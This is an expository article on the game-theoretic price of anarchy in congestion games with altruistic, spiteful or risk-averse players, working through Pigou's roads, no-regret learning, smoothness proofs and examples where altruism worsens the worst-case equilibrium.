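# The price of anarchy when players are altruistic, spiteful or risk-averse

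## What does the price of anarchy measure, and how are altruism, spite and risk aversion added to it?

The price of anarchy is a ratio from game theory that compares the worst outcome self-interested players can settle into with the best outcome a planner with full control could arrange. A value of 1 means that selfishness does not harm the group, and a value of 2 means that the group's total cost may be twice the minimum. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the ratio in 1999, and computer scientists have since calculated it for road traffic, computer networks, auctions and shared infrastructure.

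Most of these calculations assume that players minimise only their own costs and judge those costs correctly. People don't reliably do either. Drivers let others merge, bidders sometimes enjoy a rival's loss, and many commuters prefer a slow, dependable route to one that is faster on average. Since the late 2000s, a smaller literature has covered how the price of anarchy changes when players put positive or negative weight on others' costs or dislike uncertain costs. This work relies on a few definitions, most of which can be introduced with a problem about two roads.

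### Two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou used the example in 1920. Many drivers, with total traffic of size 1, want to get from one town to another. The highway takes one hour no matter how many people use it. The shortcut takes x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it, so it is quick when nearly empty and as slow as the highway when everyone is on it.

In game theory, the drivers are players and the roads are their strategies. Each player i has a cost Cᵢ(s), here the travel time, which depends on the list s of everyone's choices. The social cost C(s) is the sum of all players' costs, though the theory also allows a smaller social cost, which researchers use for some games. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can lower their cost by changing only their own choice.

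The shortcut never takes longer than the highway, so in equilibrium all of Pigou's drivers take it. Everyone travels for an hour, so the social cost is 1. To minimize the social cost, a planner would send half the traffic each way. The highway drivers would still need an hour, the shortcut drivers would need half an hour, and the social cost would be ½·1 + ½·½ = ¾. Dividing the equilibrium cost by the lowest possible cost gives 4/3, the price of anarchy of this game.

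The loss arises because selfish drivers ignore the delay they cause others. A driver on the shortcut travels for x hours and also slows down everyone else there, by a total of another x hours. The marginal cost of using the shortcut, meaning the delay a traveller suffers plus the delay the traveller causes, is therefore 2x. At the planner's split, x = ½, this equals the highway's marginal cost of 1.

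Researchers usually state the price of anarchy for a whole class of games, as the largest ratio that any game in the class produces. As Meir and Parkes recount in *Playing the Wrong Game* (2016), the ratio never exceeds 4/3 when each road's delay is linear, of the form ax + b, whatever the network's shape. Pigou's two roads reach this bound. The price of stability is the same ratio with the best equilibrium in place of the worst. It shows how close to the optimum a designer could get by steering players to the best equilibrium and leaving them there.

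Apt and Schäfer (2011) point out in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* that adding a constant to every payoff changes the price of anarchy, although multiplying every payoff by a positive constant does not. Suppose that both of Pigou's roads start with the same one-hour stretch. No driver has a reason to behave differently, but the average travel time is now 2 hours at equilibrium and 1¾ hours at the optimum, so the ratio falls from 4/3 to 8/7. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) criticises this weakness in the context of traffic control and proposes measuring losses against the cost at which each traveller would give up the trip. The work on altruism and risk keeps the ordinary ratio, so its numbers depend on which cost is counted as zero.

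### Many small drivers, or a few large ones

Pigou's example is a congestion game, in which players choose resources (roads, network links, machines) that get slower with use. It is also nonatomic, which means that the players form a continuum and each is too small to affect any delay. If fₑ is the amount of traffic on road e and dₑ is that road's delay function, a driver who takes route P has the cost

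cost of P = Σ dₑ(fₑ), summed over the roads e in P.

An atomic congestion game has finitely many players, each large enough to slow a road noticeably. If xₑ is the number of players on road e, player i has the cost

Cᵢ(s) = Σ dₑ(xₑ), summed over the roads e that player i uses.

The atomic and nonatomic formulas look alike, but an atomic player who joins road e changes its delay from dₑ(xₑ) to dₑ(xₑ + 1), while a nonatomic player leaves it unchanged.

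The price of anarchy and the price of stability can differ with only two drivers. Suppose the highway takes one hour, as before, and the shortcut takes half an hour times the number of drivers on it. If both drivers take the shortcut, each travels for an hour and neither gains by moving to the highway, so this is an equilibrium with a social cost of 2. If one driver takes each road, the social cost is 1½. This is also an equilibrium, because the highway driver would still travel for an hour after moving to the shortcut, and the shortcut driver would lose half an hour by moving to the highway. It is also the best possible outcome, so the price of anarchy is 4/3 and the price of stability is 1. The two ratios are always equal in a nonatomic game where everyone faces the same delays, because all its equilibria have the same social cost.

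The price of anarchy can be higher in larger atomic games. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives the known upper bound as 5/2 for atomic congestion games with linear delays, compared with 4/3 for nonatomic ones.

### Players who learn

A bound on the cost of Nash equilibria is only useful if players reach an equilibrium. Roughgarden lists several reasons why they might not: there may be many equilibria and no way to agree on one, finding one may be computationally intractable, and some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no equilibrium in which each player sticks to a single choice. He therefore extends the price of anarchy to players who learn from repeated play.

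The learning standard is regret. After T rounds, a player looks back and asks how much lower his or her average cost would have been with one fixed choice in every round, given what the others did. Writing sᵗ for the choices in round t and s₋ᵢᵗ for the choices of everyone except i,

regret of i = (1/T) Σₜ Cᵢ(sᵗ) − min over sᵢ′ of (1/T) Σₜ Cᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢᵗ).

A learner is no-regret if its regret tends to zero or below as T grows. Simple standard algorithms achieve this whatever the other players do.

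If all players learn in this way, the record of their joint play comes closer and closer to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint choices from which no player gains by switching in advance to one fixed choice. In a formula, with s drawn from the distribution,

E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every fixed choice sᵢ′.

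Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do many other patterns of play, some of them worse. Roughgarden gives an example with four players and six resources numbered 0 to 5, where the cost of a resource equals the number of players on it. In every equilibrium with fixed choices, the four players use four different resources and each has a cost of 1, which is optimal. The condition also holds when the players use only three resources, either {0, 2, 4} or {1, 3, 5} at random, with two players on one resource and one on each of the others. Each player's average cost is then 1½. Switching in advance to resource 0 does not help, because half the time it is empty and costs 1, and half the time it is in use and costs 2 on average. The same is true of the other resources, so no player has any regret, and learners could cycle through these arrangements forever at one and a half times the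 optimal cost. A player who knew which three resources were in use would move to an empty one, but the coarse condition considers only switches made beforehand.

A price of anarchy bound over coarse correlated equilibria is a stronger guarantee than one over Nash equilibria. For many games the two have the same worst-case value, which can be shown with a smoothness proof that covers both at once.

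### A weight on other people's costs

The usual way to add altruism is to separate the cost a player bears from the cost a player acts on. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, give player i the perceived cost

(1 − αᵢ) · own cost + αᵢ · social cost.

The altruism level αᵢ is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for one who cares only about the total cost to all players. The idea is credited to the economist John Ledyard, who suggested something similar in a 1997 survey. An altruistic player counts the actual costs of others, such as their minutes in traffic, but not any altruistic feelings they may have.

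Spite enters through the same formula with a negative α. A spiteful player accepts some extra cost if doing so raises the others' total cost. The economist Igal Milchtaich studies how material outcomes change as a single "altruism coefficient" rises from negative to positive. Theorems about altruistic players often do not extend to negative values, and Chen and colleagues warn that several of theirs fail there.

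In the two-driver game, suppose first that both drivers are on the shortcut and α = ½. Staying has a perceived cost of ½·1 + ½·2 = 1½. Moving to the highway leaves the driver's own delay at one hour but cuts the total to 1½ hours, so the perceived cost falls to ½·1 + ½·1½ = 1¼. The driver therefore moves, and the bad equilibrium disappears. Now suppose that α = −½ and the drivers start from the good equilibrium, with one on each road. The highway driver's perceived cost is 1½·1 − ½·1½ = ¾, and joining the shortcut lowers it to 1½·1 − ½·2 = ½. The driver switches, which saves no time and doubles the other driver's delay, so only the bad equilibrium remains. When the other driver is on the shortcut, a selfish driver is indifferent between the two roads, so even a tiny weight on the other's delay decides the choice. This makes the game a poor basis for general conclusions about altruism.

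Nonatomic games need an extra step, because a driver of negligible size has no visible effect on the total, and a weight on the total would then do nothing. (People reason this way about pollution and their own car.) Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, solve this by starting with finitely many players and letting them become more numerous and smaller while the total traffic stays fixed. In the limit, an altruistic driver perceives a road's delay as

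dₑ(fₑ) + α · fₑ · dₑ′(fₑ),

the driver's own delay plus α times the delay that an extra unit of traffic causes to others. At α = 1 this is the marginal cost. Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, had already used a cost of this kind, with negative weights for spite. A driver with these preferences behaves exactly like a selfish driver who pays a toll equal to a fraction α of the harm he or she causes, so results about altruism in traffic are also results about partial tolls.

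On Pigou's roads, the shortcut's perceived delay becomes (1 + α)x. Drivers take the shortcut until this delay equals the highway's delay of 1, at x = 1/(1 + α). With α = ½, two thirds of the traffic takes the shortcut, the social cost is 7/9, and the ratio of social cost to the optimum drops from 4/3 to 28/27. With α = 1, the drivers reach the optimum. Spite changes nothing, since selfish drivers already all take the shortcut.

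The linear formula is a simplification, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that it describes human motives faithfully. Other economists model kindness as a response to what people believe about each other's intentions, which fits laboratory behaviour better but is much harder to use in worst-case proofs. Another advantage of the linear formula is that it resembles Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, according to which an animal helps a relative when the benefit, multiplied by their degree of relatedness, exceeds what the animal loses by helping.

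### Four versions of one model

Papers in this area define the weight differently, so comparing their values directly can be misleading. *Socially-Aware Network Design Games* (Elias, Martignon and colleagues, 2010) adds a multiple a of the social cost to each player's own cost. Chen and Kempe's weight, as Apt and Schäfer write it, applies to the average cost per player instead of the total. Caragiannis and colleagues (2010) apply the weight only to the other players' costs. Apt and Schäfer prove that these models and the α model above all describe the same behaviour once the weights are converted.

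| Model | What a player minimises | Weight that corresponds to a | Value for a = 1, n = 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias and colleagues | own + a · total | a | 1 |
| Chen and Kempe | (1 − β) · own + (β/n) · total | β = an/(1 + an) | 10/11 |
| Chen and colleagues | (1 − α) · own + α · total | α = a/(1 + a) | 1/2 |
| Caragiannis and colleagues | (1 − δ) · own + δ · others' total | δ = a/(1 + 2a) | 1/3 |

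Multiplying a player's whole cost function by a positive number never changes which choice has the lowest cost, so the equilibria stay the same. Each row can be proved with one such multiplication. For example, multiplying "own + a · total" by the positive number 1/(1 + a) gives (1 − α) · own + α · total, with α = a/(1 + a). With a = 1 and ten players, the four rows are own + total multiplied by 1, 1/11, 1/2 and 1/3.

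The player in the last column could therefore look almost completely altruistic (10/11) or mildly altruistic (1/3), depending on the paper. Conversely, a weight that looks moderate can describe weak altruism. With ten players, a weight of one half in Chen and Kempe's version means a = 1/10, which is an altruism level α of only 1/11. The notation also conflicts, since Apt and Schäfer write α for the additive weight a, and γ for what Chen and colleagues call α.

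The model of Caragiannis and colleagues matches the others only up to δ = ½, which corresponds to α = 1. At that point a player weighs everyone's costs equally, including their own. Beyond it, a player cares more about others than about themselves. Chen and colleagues deliberately exclude this case because they take altruism to mean caring about others at most as much as about oneself. At δ = 1 players ignore their own costs entirely, and the two-driver game gains a new equilibrium in which both drivers take the highway. Neither can shorten the other's trip by switching to the shortcut, and neither minds the half hour they waste by staying, so the social cost is 2 again.

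### Whose costs count

Risk aversion also changes the perceived cost, by adding a penalty for uncertainty to the expected delay. In a common version, which Meir and Parkes give as an example, a driver minimises the expected delay plus γ times the variance of the delay, where γ measures how much the driver dislikes uncertainty.

In all these models, players base their choices on one quantity but experience another, and the analyst has to choose which to use as the measure of welfare. The choice matters even on Pigou's roads. When fully altruistic drivers split evenly between the shortcut and the highway, total travel time falls from 1 to ¾. But each driver's perceived cost is still 1, as it was when all drivers were selfish, because the perceived cost of the shortcut at x = ½ is 2x = 1 and that of the highway is also 1. Measuring welfare by perceived cost would therefore miss the improvement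 in travel time.

The literature on altruism measures social cost by the players' actual costs, leaving out the altruism or spite. Chen and colleagues explain that they want to know how well the system performs, which does not depend on how individuals perceive their costs. Meir and Parkes make the same choice for every kind of bias. They define the biased price of anarchy as the true social cost of the worst equilibrium of the game that players think they are playing, divided by the lowest possible true social cost. They give two reasons for using true costs. Social cost may be the objective of whoever designs or studies the system, such as a traffic authority that wants to reduce total delay. Or the players may really care about their actual costs but fail to minimize them because they don't know about some roads, misjudge the congestion or put wrong probabilities on rare events.

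Meir and Parkes also state the objection. If people act to minimise their perceived cost, then perhaps that is their real cost, and an analyst who substitutes another is overruling their preferences. The strength of this objection seems to depend on the bias. It is weak against the second reason when the bias is a mistake, since a driver who has never heard of a road would presumably like to know about it. It is also fairly weak for altruism, because adding up perceived costs would count one person's delay again for every altruist who minds it. It is strongest for risk aversion. A commuter who accepts a few extra minutes on average for a predictable trip may be making no error, and measuring expected delay then counts those minutes as waste even though the commuter chose them. Only the designer's-objective defence is left in that case, and it justifies the measure as a statement about traffic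 rather than about how well off the travellers are.

Chen and colleagues show that in a finite game with n players who all have the same altruism level α, and whose costs add up to the social cost, the sum of perceived costs in every outcome is (1 − α + αn) times the sum of actual costs. This factor cancels from the ratio, so the price of anarchy is the same whether it is computed from perceived or actual costs. The factor no longer cancels when players have different altruism levels.

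## How does a smoothness proof work when players do not minimise their own cost?

A smoothness proof bounds the cost of an equilibrium using the cost each player would incur by switching, alone, to their part of the best outcome. Many early price of anarchy proofs used this argument for one game at a time. Roughgarden turned it into a single condition that an analyst can check for any game.

Take two outcomes, s and s\*, and write (sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ) for the outcome in which player i alone switches from sᵢ to sᵢ\* while everyone else stays put. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every such pair,

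Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s\*) + μ·C(s).

The left side adds up n terms, one for each player's separate hypothetical deviation. The right side bounds this sum by λ times the cost of s\* plus μ times the cost of s. If λ and μ are small, no player's cost depends too heavily on what the others do.

Now let s be a Nash equilibrium, let s\* be the optimum, and suppose that μ is below 1. Then

C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s), because the social cost is the sum of the players' costs;

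Σᵢ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ), because nobody gains by switching;

Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s\*) + μ·C(s), because the game is smooth;

C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s\*), after collecting the C(s) terms on the left.

The price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ) for any pair (λ, μ) that satisfies the smoothness condition. The robust price of anarchy is the smallest such bound.

In atomic congestion games where a road's delay equals its number of users, the condition can be checked road by road. Suppose x players use a road in s and y players use it in s\*. Each of those y players would find at most x + 1 users there after switching, so the road adds at most y(x + 1) to the left side. For all whole numbers x and y, y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x². The road contributes y² to C(s\*) and x² to C(s), so summing over all roads shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. Dividing 5/3 by 1 − 1/3 gives the bound of 5/2.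 The same argument covers every linear delay ax + b with nonnegative a and b.

The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only in its second line, and only for one deviation per player. The smoothness inequality must hold for every outcome s, including outcomes that no sensible player would accept. This requirement lets the bound extend beyond Nash equilibria.

### Why perceived costs break the proof

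Chen and colleagues warn that this argument does not carry over directly to altruistic players. Its first line holds only for actual costs, which add up to the social cost, but its second line holds only for perceived costs, which are what these players minimise.

Putting perceived costs into the smoothness condition gives a valid but useless bound when players are altruistic. The perceived costs of n equally altruistic players add up, as noted earlier, to (1 − α + αn) times the social cost. The condition must hold when s and s\* are the same outcome, so λ + μ must be at least 1 − α + αn, and for any μ between 0 and 1 the bound λ/(1 − μ) is at least that large too. With α = ½, the bound is at least 5.5 for ten players and 50.5 for a hundred, although the price of anarchy of linear congestion games never exceeds 3 at any uniform altruism level from 0 to 1. With spiteful players, the perceived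 costs add up to less than the social cost, so the first line of the proof is false.

Dividing all perceived costs by 1 − α + αn repairs the argument, but only if everyone is equally altruistic.

### The altruistic condition

The repair by Chen and colleagues starts from another way of writing perceived cost. Let C₋ᵢ(s) = C(s) − Cᵢ(s) be the part of the social cost that does not fall on player i. Then

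(1 − αᵢ)·Cᵢ(s) + αᵢ·C(s) = Cᵢ(s) + αᵢ·C₋ᵢ(s).

An altruistic player counts his or her own cost in full and everyone else's at a rate of αᵢ. At a Nash equilibrium, switching to sᵢ\* does not lower this quantity. Moving the term αᵢ·C₋ᵢ(s) to the other side gives

Cᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ) + αᵢ·[C₋ᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ) − C₋ᵢ(s)].

The left side is now an actual cost with no altruism in it, and adding it up over the players gives the social cost again. So the right side is what needs a cap. A game is (λ, μ, α)-smooth, where α lists one altruism level per player, if for every pair of outcomes

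Σᵢ { Cᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ) + αᵢ·[C₋ᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ) − C₋ᵢ(s)] } ≤ λ·C(s\*) + μ·C(s).

The first term in the braces is the cost player i would bear after switching. The square bracket is the resulting change in everyone else's cost, and αᵢ is its weight. When every αᵢ is zero, the bracket drops out and the condition reduces to Roughgarden's.

The bound for coarse correlated equilibria follows in a few steps. Draw s from such an equilibrium and let s\* be the optimum. The choice sᵢ\* is fixed before anyone draws s, so it is exactly the kind of switch that the coarse condition covers. The inequality for Cᵢ(s) above therefore holds on average over the draws. Summing over players puts the expected sum of actual costs on the left, which is at least E[C(s)]. Smoothness holds for each s that might be drawn, so it also holds on average, and

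E[C(s)] ≤ λ·C(s\*) + μ·E[C(s)].

Rearranging gives λ/(1 − μ) again, and Nash equilibria are a special case. None of these steps depends on the sign of αᵢ. Spite makes the later step harder, which is finding values of λ and μ that work for a particular class of games.

### Two players and two links

Suppose two players each choose one of two identical links, and a link's delay equals its number of users. In s, both players use link 1, so each has a delay of 2 and the social cost is 4. In s\*, player 1 uses link 1 and player 2 uses link 2, so the social cost is 2.

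Player 1 uses link 1 in both outcomes, so it contributes its current delay of 2 to the left side. Player 2 would move to link 2 and have a delay of 1. This move would cut player 1's delay from 2 to 1, which contributes −α. The left side is therefore 2 + 1 − α = 3 − α.

For linear congestion games with uniform altruism, Chen and colleagues use λ = (5 + 4α)/3 and μ = (1 − α)/3. The right side is then 2λ + 4μ = (14 + 4α)/3. This exceeds the left side by (5 + 7α)/3, so the condition is far from tight for this pair of outcomes.

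Counting road by road, as before, shows where the two constants come from. A player who joins a link with x users pays x + 1 and delays each of those x users by one unit, which adds αx. A player who leaves a link with x users saves each of the other x − 1 users one unit. If x players use the link in s and y use it in s\*, its share of the left side is at most

((1 + α)x + 1)·y − α·x·(x − 1),

and this has to stay below λy² + μx² for all whole numbers x and y. Two cases are decisive. With one user in each outcome, the requirement is 2 + α ≤ λ + μ. With two users in s and one in s\*, it is 3 ≤ λ + 4μ. Turning both into equalities and solving them gives exactly the λ and μ above, and Chen and colleagues prove that these values satisfy all the other cases. The ratio λ/(1 − μ) is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), which rises with α.

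In the two-link example, link 1 is one of the decisive cases. The slack arises because link 2 is empty in s and because player 1 stays on the same link but is counted, road by road, as leaving and rejoining it. A game that reaches the bound has to avoid both.

### Players who learn

For no-regret players the proof follows the same path one round at a time. Let δᵢᵗ be player i's perceived cost in round t minus the perceived cost that i would have had by playing sᵢ\* in that round. It is positive when i should have played sᵢ\*. Carrying these differences through the argument, instead of assuming that they are zero or negative, gives

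C(sᵗ) ≤ [λ·C(s\*) + Σᵢ δᵢᵗ] / (1 − μ).

In any single round the δ terms can be large, and so can the social cost. But player i's average δ over T rounds is at most i's regret, because sᵢ\* is only one of the fixed choices that regret considers. Averaging over the rounds therefore gives

average social cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s\*) + (sum of the players' regrets)/(1 − μ).

The last term vanishes as the regrets do, and it measures how much weaker the bound is if learning stops early. In a linear congestion game with ten selfish players, where μ = 1/3, an average regret of 0.01 per player adds at most 0.15 to the bound on the average social cost.

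Regret in this proof is about perceived cost, so an altruistic learner needs feedback that includes the other players' delays. A learner that tracks only its own travel time counts as selfish here, whatever its designer intended. Roughgarden stresses that the theorem holds whatever algorithm the players use, and even if they use none, as long as their regret is low.

He also covers selfish players who are close to equilibrium. If no player can cut their cost by more than a factor of 1 + ε, the bound becomes (1 + ε)λ/(1 − μ(1 + ε)), provided that μ(1 + ε) is below 1. For linear congestion games with ε = 0.1, the bound rises from 2.5 to about 2.9.

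### Mixing altruism levels

The altruistic condition has to hold separately for each list of altruism levels, and there are infinitely many lists. Chen and colleagues narrow the search by proving that the robust price of anarchy is quasi-convex in these levels. This means that if two lists, α¹ and α², are blended player by player in any proportion, the robust price of anarchy at the blend is at most the larger of its values at α¹ and α².

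The proof relies on the condition being linear. For a fixed pair of outcomes, the left side changes in proportion to the altruism levels and the right side in proportion to λ and μ. If λ₁ and μ₁ work for α¹, and λ₂ and μ₂ work for α², then adding a share γ of the first inequality to a share 1 − γ of the second shows that the blended λ and μ work for the blended list. The new bound is

[γλ₁ + (1 − γ)λ₂] / [γ(1 − μ₁) + (1 − γ)(1 − μ₂)],

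which lies between the two old ones, just as the pass rate of two classes taken together lies between their separate pass rates. In linear congestion games, selfish players have λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, and fully altruistic players have λ = 3 and μ = 0. Halfway between them are 7/3 and 1/6, for a bound of 2.8, which lies between 2.5 and 3. It is slightly above their average of 2.75, so the stronger property of convexity fails.

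The robust bound is therefore highest for some list of altruism levels that are all 0 or 1. To find this maximum, an analyst who knows only that each player's altruism lies between 0 and 1 needs to check just the groups in which each player is either entirely selfish or entirely altruistic.

Another consequence holds for any class of games in which the players are interchangeable. Suppose that three of ten players are fully altruistic and seven are selfish. The robust bound is the same whichever three are altruistic, and averaging over all the possible arrangements gives every player an altruism level of 0.3. So spreading altruism evenly gives a guarantee at least as good as concentrating the same total in a few players. Where the robust bound is loose, the worst actual equilibrium could behave differently.

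In some games, the altruism levels do not affect the calculation. Rahn and Schäfer, in *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games*, study games in which each player's cost equals the cost that the player's presence adds for society. The rest of the social cost, C₋ᵢ, is then the social cost without player i, which i cannot change. The square bracket in the altruistic condition is therefore always zero, so the robust price of anarchy is the same at every altruism level. Rahn and Schäfer use these games as a stand-in when they analyse other altruistic games.

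### Where the method is loose or fails

Roughgarden proves that, for the class of all congestion games with a given set of delay functions, the best smoothness bound equals the worst ratio that Nash equilibria without randomisation can reach. This equality can fail for narrower classes. If players choose a single link each from the same set, with linear delays, the price of anarchy for selfish players who don't randomise is 4/3. No smoothness proof can give 4/3, because the bound would also have to cover players who randomise. In the two-link game, if each player tosses a coin, they choose the same link half the time, at a total cost of 4, and different links half the time, at a total cost of 2. The expected cost is 3, which is 3/2 of the optimum. Chen and colleagues extend this example to m players on m links, where the ratio is 2 − 1/m, and prove that random choice remains an equilibrium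 at every altruism level from 0 to 1. The robust bound for this class therefore cannot fall below 2, however altruistic the players are.

Proofs of the 4/3 bound give a tighter bound than smoothness proofs because they use the equilibrium assumption more than once, or in ways that depend on the particular equilibrium. They therefore do not establish a bound for learners.

In some games, no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition. Roughgarden's example is a game in which players build a network by paying for links, and everyone's cost is infinite if the network is disconnected. When one player switches to their part of the optimum, they can disconnect the network, which makes the left side of the condition infinite. Researchers have still proved useful bounds for the Nash equilibria of such games by other methods.

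The smoothness condition has a different weakness when a designer chooses what the players minimise. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) examines Roughgarden's original condition for players whose costs do not add up to the social cost. If the sum is below the social cost in even one outcome, as with road rebates, the condition cannot be used. If the sum is above the social cost in every outcome, as with tolls, the condition applies but its bound is always too high. This is because, if the players' costs add up to at least γ times the social cost, with γ above 1, the usual argument gives a bound of λ/(γ − μ), which is smaller than the standard λ/(1 − μ). *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) had already described the framework as having a "significant weakness" for comparing the objectives that a designer might assign.

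The remedy is to subtract the players' total cost in s from the left side of the condition and add the social cost of s. When players minimise perceived costs and their actual costs add up to the social cost, the new condition is the same as the altruistic condition of Chen and colleagues. The general version also works for biases unrelated to altruism.

Even a tight bound can be a poor measure of how well a group is doing. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) puts N players on the two identical links. If they all use one link, each has a delay of N and the social cost is N². This is twice the optimum of N²/2, which an even split achieves, so it is within the bound of 5/2. Yet any player could choose a link by tossing a coin and expect a delay of (N + 1)/2, whatever the others did. With a hundred players, that is 50.5 instead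 of 100.

The crowded outcome is not an equilibrium, and no-regret players would not keep repeating it, so the example does not contradict the theorem. It shows that although every pattern of no-regret play satisfies the bound, satisfying the bound is not evidence that the players are behaving sensibly.

Another of their results is more damaging because it concerns play that does have vanishing regret. Piliouras and colleagues construct linear congestion games and learning algorithms whose regret falls as fast as theory allows, yet in every round every player makes a choice that is worse than some alternative, whatever the others do. They chose the algorithms to produce this outcome, so it does not predict how standard algorithms behave, but it shows that low regret alone is a weak standard of rationality.

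They also find that the linear bound requires delays of the form ax + b with b at least zero, a condition that real delays can violate. Suppose that a link takes 0.01 hours for a lone user and 0.1 hours for each of two users. Both delays are positive and the delay rises with use, but the line through the two points has a negative b. If two players each choose between two such links by tossing a coin, the expected cost is 5.5 times the optimum, and other delays can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

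The bound may be too pessimistic about typical learners. In the games that theorists use to show that 5/2 is attainable, the players at the bad equilibrium are indifferent between their bad choice and their optimal one. Piliouras and colleagues prove that these equilibria are unstable when players are selfish. In a three-player version, if any other player shifts even slightly towards the optimal choice, the bad choice becomes strictly worse, and learning that follows the gradient of costs moves away from it. The worst case that Chen and colleagues construct for altruistic players has the same indifference, so the same instability seems likely there, but this would need its own proof.

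## Why can caring about others make the worst outcome worse?

In some games the price of anarchy rises as players become more altruistic. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010) proved this for atomic congestion games with linear delays in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*. Total delay in the worst equilibrium can be 2.5 times the optimum if everyone is selfish, and 3 times the optimum if everyone is fully altruistic. In games where players split the price of shared facilities, the increase has no limit. The altruists in these examples actually end up with longer trips or larger bills.

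Both results have the same cause. An equilibrium rules out only improvements that one player can make alone, and a player who moves alone may harm others. A selfish player ignores that harm and moves, but an altruist takes it into account and may stay, even when everybody would gain if they all moved together.

### Linear delays

When every player has the same altruism level α between 0 and 1, the price of anarchy of atomic congestion games with linear delays is

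(5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

This bound is (5 − δ)/(2 − δ) in terms of δ, the weight that Caragiannis and colleagues put on the other players' costs. Their theorem covers equilibria in which players do not randomise. Chen and colleagues noticed that the proof was a smoothness argument, so the bound also holds for coarse correlated equilibria and no-regret learners.

The proof starts by replacing every delay *ax* + *b* with *d*(*x*) = *x*. Multiplying all delays by the same whole number clears any fractions and leaves the ratio of costs unchanged. A road with delay *ax* then becomes *a* roads in a row, each with delay *x*. For the fixed part *b*, each player gets *b* private roads, each with a delay of 1 because only that player ever uses it. In the two-driver game, doubling the delays gives *x* on the shortcut and 2 on the highway, so the shortcut remains one road and the highway becomes two private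 roads for each driver. This doubles every driver's cost in every outcome, so the equilibria and the ratio stay the same.

Let x players use a road in the equilibrium and y players use it in the optimum. With the road-by-road count and the λ and μ given earlier, the theorem follows if, for all whole numbers x and y,

((1 + α)x + 1)·y − α·x·(x − 1) ≤ (5 + 4α)/3 · y² + (1 − α)/3 · x².

Chen and colleagues prove this by treating x = y, x > y and x < y separately. There is also a shorter route. Multiplying by 3 and moving everything to the right side turns the inequality into

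(5 + 4α)y² + (1 + 2α)x² − 3(1 + α)xy − 3αx − 3y ≥ 0.

For any fixed x and y, the left side is a straight line in α, so if it is at least zero at α = 0 and at α = 1, it is at least zero for every α in between.

- At α = 0 it equals x² − 3xy + 5y² − 3y. For y = 0 this is x². For y = 1 it is (x − 1)(x − 2), which is never negative for whole numbers. For y ≥ 2 its smallest value over all x is 2.75y² − 3y, which is positive.
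- At α = 1 it equals 3·[(x − y)(x − y − 1) + 2y(y − 1)]. Both products multiply consecutive whole numbers, so neither is negative.

This completes the proof. The bound rises fastest when players are nearly selfish, and it drops slightly below 2.5 for mild spite.

The price of anarchy also keeps rising when players care more about others than about themselves (δ above ½). Caragiannis and colleagues show that it is then (2 − δ)/(1 − δ), which is 3 at δ = ½ and 11 at δ = 0.9, and grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

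### Three players who won't move

Chen and colleagues use a three-player game to show that the bound is exact. The game has three main roads, h₀, h₁ and h₂, each with delay (1 + α)x, and three side streets, g₀, g₁ and g₂, each with delay x. Each player chooses between a short route with two roads and a long route with three.

| Player | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h₀, g₀ | h₁, h₂, g₁ |
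| 2 | h₁, g₁ | h₀, h₂, g₂ |
| 3 | h₂, g₂ | h₀, h₁, g₀ |

Let α = ½, so the delay on a main road is 1.5 times the number of players on it. If everyone takes the short route, nobody shares a road. Each player's cost is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, and the social cost is 7.5, the lowest possible. If everyone takes the long route, two players share each main road and one player uses each side street. Each player's cost is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, and the social cost is 21, which is 2.8 times the optimum. The formula gives the same ratio, 7/2.5 = 2.8.

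The long routes form an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 alone switches to the short route. The delay rises to 4.5 on h₀, which players 2 and 3 already use, and to 2 on g₀, which player 3 already uses. Player 1's cost falls only from 7 to 6.5. Player 2's delay rises by 1.5 on h₀ and falls by 1.5 on h₂, which player 1 has left, so player 2's cost stays at 7. Player 3's delay rises by 1.5 on h₀ and by 1 on g₀ but falls by 1.5 on h₁, so player 3's cost rises from 7 to 8.

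Switching therefore saves player 1 0.5 and raises the others' total cost by 1. Player 1's perceived cost is ½·7 + ½·21 = 14 before the switch and ½·6.5 + ½·21.5 = 14 after it, so player 1 has no reason to move. By symmetry, the same is true of players 2 and 3.

If one player switches alone, the social cost rises from 21 to 21.5. If two switch together, it drops from 21 to 17, and if all three switch, it drops to 7.5.

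In this game, the short route is strictly faster whatever the other two players do, so selfish players always reach the optimum, including when they learn by avoiding regret. Raising the altruism level from 0 to ½ raises this game's price of anarchy from 1 to 2.8.

The example depends on how steeply delay rises on the main roads. If the delay were x, as on the side streets, a player switching alone would save nothing, and the long routes would be an equilibrium for selfish players too, at 2.5 times the optimum. A steeper slope adds more delay to the long routes than to the short ones, because two players share each main road when everyone takes the long route. It also lets a player save time by switching alone, so selfish players would switch. Altruists with α = ½ stay on the long routes until the time saved by switching alone reaches half the harm it does to others.

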